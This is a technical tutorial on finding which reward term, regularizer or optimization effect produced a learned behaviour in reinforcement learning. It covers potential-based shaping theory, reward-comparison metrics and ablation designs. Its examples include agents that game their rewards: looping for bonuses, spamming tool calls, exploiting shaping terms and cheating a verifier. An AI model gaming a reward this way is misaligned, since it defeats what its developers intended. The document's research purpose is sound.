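# Ablation and retraining designs for finding which reward term produced a learned behaviour

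## The possible sources of a learned behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a rule scores what it did, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These systems, called agents, often learn habits that nobody intended. For example, OpenAI's chat models began mentioning goblins in their metaphors, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a reward for a playful personality.

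It is hard to find what produced a learned behaviour because the reward used in training is seldom a single score. Developers add extra rewards to guide learning and penalties to keep the agent within limits, and the learning algorithm has its own side effects. Ablation and retraining experiments are designed to separate these influences. The experimenter changes one part of the training setup, retrains, usually several times, and counts how often the resulting agents show the behaviour.

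### The training objective

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it is in a *state* s, takes an *action* a and receives a reward r. For a walking robot, the state might be the angles of its joints and the action a set of torques. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of it saved partway through training.

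Rewards often arrive late, so the agent learns from the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards weighted less, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1; at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The *advantage* of an action is the average return after taking it, minus the policy's average return from the same state. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same symbols for states, actions, rewards, policies and discounting.

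With all the usual additions in place, the algorithm tries to maximize

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (w₀r₀ + w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + α · H(π)

where E is an average over episodes and the weights w set how much each reward counts. The *base reward* r₀ expresses the task itself: the answer was right, the robot reached the door. The other r's are whatever else the developer chose to score, such as tidy formatting or progress towards the goal. A term that the developer adds to speed up or guide learning is a *shaping term*.

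The last two parts, called *regularizers*, act on the policy directly, regardless of how well it does the task. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own outputs. It measures how far the policy has moved from a *reference policy* π₀, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. At β = 0.04, an output that is ten times as likely under the new policy as under π₀ adds 0.04 × ln 10, or about 0.09, to the penalty. H is entropy, −Σ π log π, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it nearly always does the same thing. An entropy bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives.

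A common algorithm for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has its own way of estimating the advantage. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores each, and compares each with its siblings:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one response in a group of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the successful response gets an advantage of 1.5 and each failure gets −0.5. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update from that prompt, "however many of those rollouts were wrong", as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts it.

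### Four candidate sources

A behaviour in a trained policy may come from the base reward. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, describes a search agent that spammed tool calls when its reward scored only the answer and so did not penalise wasted searches.

Shaping terms are often suspected as the source of a learned behaviour. Verma trained a search agent on a five-component reward that scored conduct as well as answers. The agent exploited the added components, and the remedy was to make the reward conditional on correctness. One special kind of shaping, *potential-based shaping*, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is a score for each state and s′ is the next state.

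Regularizers can produce behaviour of their own. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy coefficient of 0.005. By step 40 its entropy had risen so sharply that next-token probabilities were almost flat across the vocabulary, and its worked solutions had given way to largely meaningless strings. A coefficient of 0.001 did not have this effect. No reward term favoured meaningless text, but spreading probability over hundreds of thousands of useless tokens is the easiest way to earn an entropy bonus.

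The last possible source is *optimization dynamics*, meaning effects of the learning algorithm, its settings and its random choices that no term of the objective favours. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*. They trained a small language model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target, and rewarded it only for solving the puzzle. They then measured how often the model admitted its failures. They kept the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), the data order and the objective constant, and changed only how the software split each batch into smaller pieces. The split would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but it changes the rounding in a computer's floating-point arithmetic. Across six configurations, the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from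 0.186 to 0.848, while the share of puzzles it solved stayed between 0.327 and 0.463.

These sources can overlap. Software has to estimate the KL penalty from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that some ways of using the estimate produce biased gradients and can destabilize training, even when the estimate itself is unbiased. If removing a KL penalty also removes a behaviour, the behaviour may therefore have come partly from the penalty as written and partly from the code that approximated it.

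### The causal question

A policy's *behaviour rate* is the share of its evaluation episodes or responses that show the behaviour. Training many policies with the same reward and settings but different seeds gives a distribution of behaviour rates, which can be wide. In 20 retrainings of one recipe, Feng and colleagues saw rates of admitted failure from 0.257 to 0.903. The causal question about a reward term is how this distribution would change if only that term were different and the training budget stayed the same.

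König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, supply the formal version. They define a recipe-specific treatment effect as the expected outcome with a change to the training recipe, minus the expected outcome without it. They count the seeds as part of the recipe. For a question about a reward term it makes more sense to average over them, as *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does when it fixes the recipe and the number of updates, changes one ingredient and takes the expectation over seeds. Writing B(s) for the behaviour rate of the policy that seed s yields, the average effect of a term is

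Δ = E[B(s) with the term] − E[B(s) without it]

The question above concerns the distribution because Δ can miss important effects. When Feng and colleagues added a KL penalty on failed, well-formed responses, the mean rate of admission stayed roughly the same, but the standard deviation across runs fell from 0.189 to 0.089. An experimenter who compared only the means would have concluded that the penalty had no effect on the behaviour.

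Fixing the budget, in updates or environment steps, keeps an arm (all the runs that share one reward and one set of settings) from looking different only because it trained longer. Arms can still differ in progress, because a term can also act by slowing learning. Feng and colleagues checked for this by comparing their penalized runs with an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalized ones, chosen so that both solved equally many puzzles. The unpenalized spread at that point was 0.139, so slower progress accounted for a fair part of the narrowing, but not all of it. Whether to count that part as an effect of the term depends on the question being asked, and someone deciding whether to keep the term in a fixed-length run should count it.

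The effect of removing a reward term is also recipe-specific. Removal may leave the behaviour unchanged in one mixture of rewards, because another term favours the same behaviour, but eliminate it in a different mixture.

Finding which term caused a behaviour is harder than finding which term rewards it, meaning which term gives higher scores to outputs that show it. Anyone with the reward functions and a set of outputs can find the terms that reward a behaviour without training anything, and this is a good way to list candidate causes. But two terms may both reward a behaviour when either would have been enough to produce it, and a behaviour may become more common even though no term rewards it. The Countdown runs include an example of the latter. Only failed responses contain an admission of failure, so in groups that mix solved and failed attempts, the outcome reward favours responses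 without an admission. Feng and colleagues found this in all 517 of the relevant groups. After 300 training steps, 10 of the 20 runs nonetheless admitted failure more often than the starting model.

More refined accounting of reward components has the same limit. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines an "influence" score for how much each component contributes to an agent's decisions. In a simulated landing task, the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence, which suggests that the agent may have relied on them too heavily. But an agent trained without the velocity reward might still have learned to land in the same way from the other two, and only retraining would show whether it does.

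The term that produced a behaviour can also be one that makes up little of the reward in the training log. Take four responses to a question too hard for the model. All four earn 1 for correct formatting and 0 for the answer, and one earns an extra 0.1 for brevity. Formatting makes up about 98% of the logged reward, but under GRPO it contributes nothing to the advantage, because subtracting the group mean removes any reward that is constant within the group. The totals are 1.1, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.025 and a sample standard deviation of 0.05, so the brief response gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others −0.5. Brevity determines the direction of learning because it is the only term that varies, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it the same advantages as a correct answer worth a full point in the earlier example. *Decomposer* (2026) warns more generally that components with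 high variance can dominate the advantage whatever weights the developer intended.

Dr. GRPO, the variant that Jiang and colleagues build on, leaves out the division, so the brief response would get an advantage of only 0.075. The same reward terms thus produce very different advantages under two closely related algorithms. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) describe a related difficulty in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. When a trained policy does the wrong thing, it is often hard to tell from its behaviour whether the reward was wrong or the algorithm failed to optimize it.

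### Measuring the behaviour

A behaviour rate needs a scoring rule that defines what counts as an instance and what goes in the denominator. Small changes to this rule can change the rate substantially. In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model eight times. Their conservative automatic detector put the rates of admitted failure between 0.056 and 0.628. After calibration against blind reading of the outputs, the range for the same eight runs was 0.173 to 1.000. Their rate covers only failed attempts, excludes responses that never terminated, and counts badly formatted failures as non-admissions. If removing a reward term makes a model better at the task, the remaining failures are fewer and probably harder, which alone can change a rate per failure.

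The experimenter should settle all this before any run starts. Someone who has seen the results can nearly always find a definition under which the suspected term appears responsible, even in good faith. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a study of agents that exploit their reward, shows one way to guard against this. From the third round of experiments on, the researchers wrote their predictions, tests and scoring scripts into a file before each round of training and recorded the file's cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the contents. They also sorted behaviour into categories in a fixed order, which determined in advance where to put an episode that fit two of them.

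Every arm also needs the same evaluation prompts or starting states and the same sampling settings. Otherwise a difference between arms may come from the evaluation. The evaluation set needs to be large enough to measure the behaviour precisely. For a true rate of one half, the standard error is about 0.083 with 36 independent responses and 0.022 with 500. Verma recounts an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the set grew to 500. More responses give a more precise measurement of one trained policy, but they don't show how a policy trained with another seed would have turned out.

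Comparing total reward, which the training software logs anyway, is not an adequate substitute for this work. Total reward is a poor guide even within one arm; Verma reports a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. Totals from arms with different rewards are not comparable. If one arm gives 0.2 for a short answer and the other does not, two identical policies that always answer briefly will have totals 0.2 apart. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) modified the reward in two of its five experiments, so it compared agents across experiments by success rate instead.

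*Eureka* (2023), which uses a language model to write reward functions, likewise evaluates the resulting policies on one task metric, using the same algorithm and settings and five training runs for each reward. However, engineers had tuned those settings for the official human-written rewards, which put the newly written rewards at a disadvantage even though the metric was the same.

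## What shaping theory predicts before any retraining

Retraining is expensive, but an experimenter can rule out one explanation without it if they know that the suspected reward term is potential-based shaping. Such shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so the term did not make the behaviour more worthwhile than its alternatives.

The result comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which traced some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to terms that lacked the potential-based form. Klassen's 2016 lecture on that paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a case from 1998. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because part of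 every circle led towards the goal and earned the reward.

### Why the optimal policies stay the same

Over a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, with the usual discounting, a potential-based term pays

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The sum telescopes because γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later potential before the last. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, so the sum converges to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

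Let Q(s, a) be the average return after taking action a in state s and following some policy from then on. Under the shaped reward it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, shaping does not change the ranking of actions in any state. It does not change the advantages either, because the policy's average return from s also falls by Φ(s). Klassen points out that the identity holds for every policy, not only optimal ones, so a policy whose return is two points below the best without shaping is also two points below the best with it.

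Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added term is not potential-based, it changes the optimal policies for some base reward in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that partial knowledge of the environment often doesn't make more terms safe. Even if we know that the environment is a grid and are unsure only where the walls are, no other additive term is safe in every case, provided the agent may be able to choose which neighbouring state it enters. A term of another form may still be harmless in a particular environment, but showing this requires a separate argument or an experiment.

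The original theorem does not mention regularizers, but it extends to them easily. Shaping lowers the return of every policy from a given start by the same Φ(s₀). An entropy bonus or KL penalty depends on the policy and not on the reward, so adding one leaves the ranking of policies as it was. The formula for the optimal policy shows the same thing. With an entropy bonus of weight α at each step, the best policy is a softmax,

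π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α)

where Q now includes future entropy bonuses. Replacing Q(s, a) with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−Φ(s)/α), which cancels. With a KL penalty of weight β instead, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β), and the factor exp(−Φ(s)/β) cancels in the same way.

### A loop that collects a bonus

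Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 is in state A. It can finish, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or move to state B, from which the only move leads back to A. Without shaping, going back and forth forever gives no reward, so the agent should finish.

Now add a plain bonus w for each step from A to B, so that an agent in the loop collects it on every second step. The loop is worth

w + 0.81w + 0.81²w + … = w / 0.19 ≈ 5.26w

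The loop beats finishing once w exceeds 1.9. At w = 5 it is worth 26.3, and the optimal policy never finishes.

A potential-based term can give the same reward of 5 for the step to B. Suppose Φ(A) = 4 and Φ(B) = 10, with a potential of 0 after the episode ends. The step to B then gives 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, but the step back gives 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −6.4. Each round trip totals 5 − 0.9 × 6.4 = −0.76, and looping forever totals −0.76 / 0.19 = −4. Finishing from A gives the usual 10 plus a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4, for a total of 6.

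| Choice in state A | No shaping | Plain bonus of 5 | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Loop forever | 0 | 26.3 | −4 |

The potential-based term shifts both choices by −Φ(A) = −4, so finishing is still better by 10. But early in training the two shaped agents may look alike, since each earns 5 the first time it steps to B.

### Shaping as a set of starting values

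Potential-based shaping leaves the incentives unchanged, and its effect on Q-learning, a common algorithm, can be stated exactly. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step it moves the entry for that state and action by a fraction of the error r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a), which is the gap between the old estimate and one based on the observed reward r and next state s′.

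Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two such learners. One receives the shaping term. The other does not, but its table starts out higher by Φ(s) in every entry for state s. Suppose the gap between the tables is still Φ(s) at some point in training. The shaped learner's next error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

The unshaped learner's error contains the same two potentials, because its entries for s′ are higher by Φ(s′) and its entry for s is higher by Φ(s). Both tables therefore change by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same, which completes the proof by induction. In the loop example, a shaped learner that starts with zeros gets a reward of 5 for its first step from A to B, so its error is 5. The unshaped learner starts with 4 for both actions in A and 10 for the move in B. It gets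 no reward for the step, so its error is 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5.

The proof assumes that the learners have the same experiences and the same learning rate. To keep behaving alike, they must also choose actions based only on the differences between Q-values within a state. Always taking the action with the highest Q-value satisfies this condition, as do the usual ways of exploring, such as occasionally taking a random action or sampling from a softmax. Wiewiora states that the result extends to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods, which also learn from the difference between successive estimates.

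Under these conditions, removing a potential-based term is equivalent to changing the table's initial values. Wiewiora notes that an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal if the initial values are below the optimal ones, but only polynomial time if they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic. With a fixed training budget, the agent could therefore reach the goal in every run of one arm and in no run of the other, even though both arms have the same optimal policies.

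### Interpreting a removal

If removing a truly potential-based term makes the behaviour disappear, the term affected learning speed, exploration or the choice among equally good policies, not the incentive for the behaviour. If every optimal policy includes the behaviour, some other part of the objective favours it, and the run without the term should also show it after enough training. If no optimal policy includes the behaviour, the run with the term had not reached an optimum, and the optimization dynamics explain the behaviour.

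The theory also predicts that changing the term's weight will not change the optimal policies, because any multiple of a potential is another potential.

An experiment with a simulated humanoid robot illustrates this reasoning. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained the robot to run under three reward conditions, with ten runs of each. The first had only baseline rewards and penalties. The second added direct rewards for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned leg joints. The third used the same three quantities as potentials. With the baseline alone, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping removed this behaviour.

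The direct arm has an obvious incentive to keep the legs straight, because one of its terms rewards exactly that. The potential-based arm should have had almost no such incentive, so the course of learning is the likelier explanation there. Jeon and colleagues suggest that inward-turned legs gave the robot sideways stability, which helped it avoid early termination at the start of training, and that the habit then persisted. Body height fits this account. The direct arm averaged 0.596 metres, almost exactly its target height, while the potential-based arm settled at 0.639. If shaping had only helped the potential-based arm find a better way to run, one would expect the legs to straighten because that helps with the task, and the height to drift from a target that is no longer rewarded.

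Shaping can change behaviour more when several policies tie for the highest return. *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) includes a base reward that scores only the final state of a plan, so without discounting, a long plan and a short one with the same outcome earn the same. Adding a potential-based term to this reward barely changed the average share of problems solved over three runs, from 40.4% to 41.6%, but the shaped agents often produced much longer solutions than agents trained on some of the other rewards in the study. A preference for long plans could arise here without any reward for length. An entropy bonus removes the ties because the softmax formula gives a single optimal policy. A KL penalty does the same among the actions that the reference policy allows.

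### What breaks the guarantee

The shaping term in the code often differs from the one in the theorem. The most common problem occurs at the end of an episode. When a trajectory stops after N steps, a remainder of γᴺΦ(s_N) is left over, and it depends on where the agent chose to stop. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first state yields 1,000γ and entering the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the wrong state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. The same problem can occur in the two-state loop. If the state after finishing has a potential of −12 instead of 0, finishing is worth 10 − 10.8 − 4 = −4.8, which is worse than the −4 from looping.

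An earlier remedy set the shaping reward to zero on the last step. This fails because the total shaping reward then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on the agent's choices. Grześ instead sets the potential to zero at whatever state a trajectory stops in, including when a time limit ends it. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in trajectories that pass through it.

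This rule assumes that the algorithm counts all reward after the last step as zero. At a time limit, many programs instead use an estimate of future reward from the critic, a network trained to predict returns. That estimate already contains −Φ(s_N), so the ordinary potential is correct in this case, and setting it to zero would introduce an error.

Because of how episodes end, the theorem can exempt few of the rewards used for language models from experimental testing. Training often gives each finished response a single undiscounted total. A potential-based term with zero potential at the end adds −Φ(prompt) to the total of every response to that prompt, and GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group mean. A term that changes GRPO's advantages in this setup is therefore not potential-based. Rewards for format, brevity or tone differ between responses to the same prompt, so their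 effects have to be tested experimentally.

The discount factor in the shaping term must match the one the agent uses for its returns. Jeon and colleagues used 1 in the shaping term and 0.99 in the learning algorithm, because training was faster and more stable that way, and acknowledged that this gave up strict invariance. The size of the deviation is easy to calculate:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

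The bracketed part is a proper potential-based term. The remainder directly rewards being in states with high potential, at one hundredth of the strength. With the listed weights, holding the target height earns about 0.01 per step, compared with up to 10 for matching the commanded speed, so the remainder probably had little effect on how the robot ran.

It can matter elsewhere. If the shaping discount in the loop example is set to 1 and the potentials are doubled, to 8 for A and 20 for B, the step to B gives a reward of 12 and the step back gives −12. The agent discounts the later reward, so each round trip is worth 12 − 10.8 = 1.2. Repeating the loop indefinitely is worth 6.3, while finishing is worth only 10 − 8 = 2.

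Clipping the reward after adding the shaping term breaks the telescoping sum, because it changes some rewards without changing their counterparts. With Φ(A) = 10 and Φ(B) = 13, the step from A to B gives a reward of 1.7, the step back gives −4, and finishing gives 0. Looping forever is worth −10, so the agent should finish. If the software limits rewards to the range from −1 to 1, these rewards become 1, −1 and 0. A round trip is then worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent should loop.

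Normalization is safer but can still change the optimal policy. Without a regularizer, dividing all rewards by a fixed positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With a KL penalty, dividing the reward by c has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by c. Suppose the software divides rewards by their running standard deviation, and a shaping term doubles that deviation. Removing the term then halves the effective KL penalty, so a behaviour that depends on the penalty may change even though the term was potential-based. Subtracting a running average from each reward changes how much each extra step is worth in tasks where the agent can end the episode early.

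Some terms called potential-based shaping use a potential that depends on the action as well as the state. The sum still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. Taking the action with the highest shaped value can then give a different policy, unless the agent adds Φ(s, a) back before choosing. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, pursue action-dependent shaping that still preserves the optimal policies, so action dependence alone does not prove that a term changed the incentives.

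A potential may also change during training, for example because a network is still learning it. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the invariance result from fixed potentials to ones that change over time. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in each state. The potential added on arrival in a state is then the same one subtracted on leaving it, so the terms cancel as before. If the program updates Φ in the middle of an episode and recomputes both potentials at every step, the two values no longer match. Even when the code is correct, Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because a table filled in before training cannot include later changes to the potential.

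Neural networks also weaken the guarantee, though less obviously, because shaping changes what the critic has to learn. It must learn Q(s, a) − Φ(s) instead of Q(s, a), and if Φ has sharp edges that the network smooths over, the error will not cancel between actions. A policy network that can represent only some policies does no harm by itself, since shaping lowers the return of all of them by the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Wiewiora's proof covers tables and leaves restricted state representations to later work. With networks, the theorem describes the objective but does not determine which policy a finite run will find.

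### Checking whether a coded term is potential-based

The experimenter can first check in the code that the term has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is a function of state, s is the current state and s′ is the next state. The term should use the agent's own γ and the correct potential at the end of an episode, and nothing should clip the summed reward afterwards. If Φ is hard to identify, for example because the term is a learned network or has many conditions, the experimenter can test the term's output instead.

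A shaping term can be tested on logged episodes that begin in the same state and run to their natural end. If the term is potential-based, its discounted sum must be the same in all of them, however differently the agent behaved. In the loop example, the potential-based term sums to −4 whether the agent finishes or loops, whereas the plain bonus sums to 0 for finishing and 26.3 for looping. Jenner and colleagues prove the converse for tasks without an end. If all infinite trajectories from the same start give the same sum, the term is potential-based. For fragments of episodes, the sums need to match only between fragments with the same first state, last state and length.

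Jenner and colleagues also describe a local version that compares only pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end. In a grid where each step east earns a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9, going east and then north earns 1, but going north and then east earns 0.9, so the bonus is not potential-based. If both routes in every such pair earn the same discounted total, the bonus is potential-based, provided that any two first steps from a state can lead to a common state one step later.

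When a term is not purely potential-based, the experimenter can measure how far it is from being so. Jenner and colleagues prove that on a finite set of transitions any reward splits into a potential-based part and a remainder, which is unique once the experimenter has decided how much weight to give each transition. The experimenter finds the split by least squares, choosing the Φ that brings γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as close as possible to the term. The remainder is the part that could change the incentives, and the experimenter can retrain with only that part removed.

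Another method is to compare the whole reward with and without the term. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance for this purpose, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward into a canonical form,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the experimenter chooses. If R contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the average contains the same quantity with the opposite sign, and the two cancel. Applied to a shaping term alone, C gives zero on every transition if the term is potential-based and, for γ below 1, only then.

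EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance, √(1 − ρ)/√2. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and positive rescaling. In a task where a point moves along a line towards the origin, Gleave and colleagues compared a sparse reward with a shaped version of it and found an EPIC distance below 0.001. Correlating the total returns of episodes instead gave a distance of 0.56 for an equivalent pair of rewards, because the episodes began in different states and so had different values of −Φ(s₀). The test on logged episodes fails for the same reason if the experimenter mixes starting states.

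A positive distance does not show that the term changed the optimal policy in the environment being studied. Gleave and colleagues describe two gridworld rewards at a distance of 0.27 that have the same optimal policy when the agent always moves where it intends. The optimal policies differ only if the floor is slippery. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of EPIC's type is "sound", so a small positive distance does not guarantee a correspondingly small loss.

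EPIC can also miss faults in how the program handles the end of an episode. If the experimenter gives it only the formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), it will not flag a term whose terminal potential is nonzero. To detect the fault, the experimenter has to include the terminal state in the comparison as a state that leads only to itself, with the zero reward that the program actually gives there.

The random draws in the canonical form can pair states that never follow one another. Hand-written reward code may return arbitrary values for such transitions. A learned reward was not trained on them, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that its outputs there are inaccurate. The split by Jenner and colleagues avoids this problem by using only transitions that can occur.

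All of these tests depend on which transitions the experimenter samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true reward of a maze task except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert. Only a mixture of the two policies visited the remote state often enough to raise the distance to 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage averaged a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for agents trained on the true reward.

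## Removing reward terms and retraining

When theory cannot rule out a reward term as the cause of a behaviour, the most direct test is to remove the term and retrain. In a *term ablation*, all arms use the same starting model, data, algorithm, settings and training budget. Only the reward differs, so any difference in how often the behaviour occurs that exceeds the usual variation between seeds comes from the change in reward.

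If the reward is a weighted sum, the experimenter removes a term by setting its weight to zero. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead multiplies the score from a verifier, which checks the answer, by the score from a discriminator, a network that judges how closely an output matches human demonstrations. Setting either factor to zero would make the whole reward zero, so the experimenter removes a factor by setting it to 1. The choice between adding and multiplying the scores made little difference in bug fixing but a large difference in a coding version of Countdown, where a sum still rewarded solutions that cheated the verifier.

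### Leave-one-out, add-one-in and factorial designs

N is the set of k reward terms suspected of producing the behaviour. For any subset S of N, v(S) is the average behaviour rate of policies trained with the terms in S and none of the other suspected terms. Every arm usually includes the base reward, so v(∅) is the rate under the base reward alone.

| Design | Arms for k terms | Arms for 5 terms | Effect of term i |
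|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | k + 1 | 6 | v(N) − v(N without i) |
| Add-one-in | k + 1 | 6 | v(i alone) − v(∅) |
| Full factorial | 2ᵏ | 32 | the effect of i in every mixture of the other terms |

*Leave-one-out* ablation has one arm with the full reward and one arm without each term. It estimates what would happen if the developer deleted a single term from the current reward. *Add-one-in* ablation has one arm with none of the suspected terms and one arm with each term alone. It shows whether a term can produce the behaviour without the others. A *full factorial* design has an arm for every combination of terms. Together, the leave-one-out and add-one-in arms cover all 8 combinations of three terms, but only 12 of the 32 combinations of five.

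If the base reward is also being tested as a possible cause, the arm with every term removed has no reward. Every GRPO advantage is zero, so without an entropy bonus the policy does not change. The experimenter can skip that training run and use the starting model's behaviour rate for the arm.

Full factorials are rare mainly because they take so much compute. *ReFIne* (2025) trains reasoning models on a reward with four terms, and a single GRPO run took about two days. The researchers therefore ran their reward ablations only on their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and removed individual terms. A factorial over all four terms would have needed 16 runs without repeats, which would take about a month if run one after another.

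For a similar number of runs, though, a factorial estimates each term's effect more precisely than a leave-one-out study. With five terms and one run per arm, a factorial has 32 runs, 16 with a given term and 16 without it. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the average effect of that term has a standard error of σ√(1/16 + 1/16), or about 0.35σ. A leave-one-out study with five runs in each of its six arms uses 30 runs but compares only five with five, so its standard error is about 0.63σ. However, the factorial estimate averages over every mixture of the other terms, including many that no developer would use, while the leave-one-out estimate measures the effect of removing a term from the full reward.

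A partial factorial design needs fewer runs than a full one but leaves some effects unknown. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a rubric-based score alone, a global score alone, both together, and both with added code checks. The combined rewards did better on a test of instruction following. But these arms show the effect of the code checks only when the other two scores are also used. The interaction between the rubric and global scores cannot be computed without an arm that has none of the three.

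### When two terms favour the same behaviour

Suppose a language model has started ending every answer with a summary. Term A rewards complete answers and term B rewards readable ones, and both give higher scores to answers with summaries. The middle column below shows the behaviour rates from a full factorial. The last column shows a different case, in which the behaviour appears only when both terms are present.

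| | Either term is enough | Both terms are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rate with A alone | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Rate with B alone | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Rate with both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Leave-one-out effect of A, B | 0.05, 0 | 0.85, 0.85 |
| Add-one-in effect of A, B | 0.85, 0.80 | 0, 0 |
| Interaction | −0.80 | +0.85 |
| Shapley value of A, B | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.425, 0.425 |

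In the first case, either term alone is enough to produce the summaries, so leave-one-out misses their effect. Removing A lowers the rate by 0.05 and removing B does not lower it, but removing both cuts it from 0.90 to 0.05. An experimenter who removed only one term at a time might blame the base reward or the optimizer. Add-one-in has the opposite problem in the second case, where each term appears harmless alone.

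The *interaction* measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects:

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

In the first case this is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.85 + 0.05 = −0.80. A negative value means that the terms substitute for one another, and a positive value that they depend on one another. *SAVOIR* (2026), which trains language models for social conversation, reports results with an interaction close to zero. Two changes to how the reward assigns credit improved a goal-completion score by 3.1% and 4.2% separately and by 7.5% together, which is 0.2 more than the sum of the separate gains. In such cases, leave-one-out and add-one-in would give nearly the same answer.

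Some studies add terms one at a time in a single order, which needs only k + 1 arms but can hide redundancy. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) starts with an outcome reward for mathematics, then adds a style penalty and a reward for following the plan. Scores rose at each step on all four starting models, and the paper concludes that the terms are complementary rather than redundant. But in the summary experiment, adding B and then A also raises the rate at each step, from 0.05 to 0.85 to 0.90, although B contributes nothing once A is present. The gains can also be small. On the 30-problem AIME 2025 competition, one model gained 6.7 percentage points from each added term, which amounts to two more problems solved.

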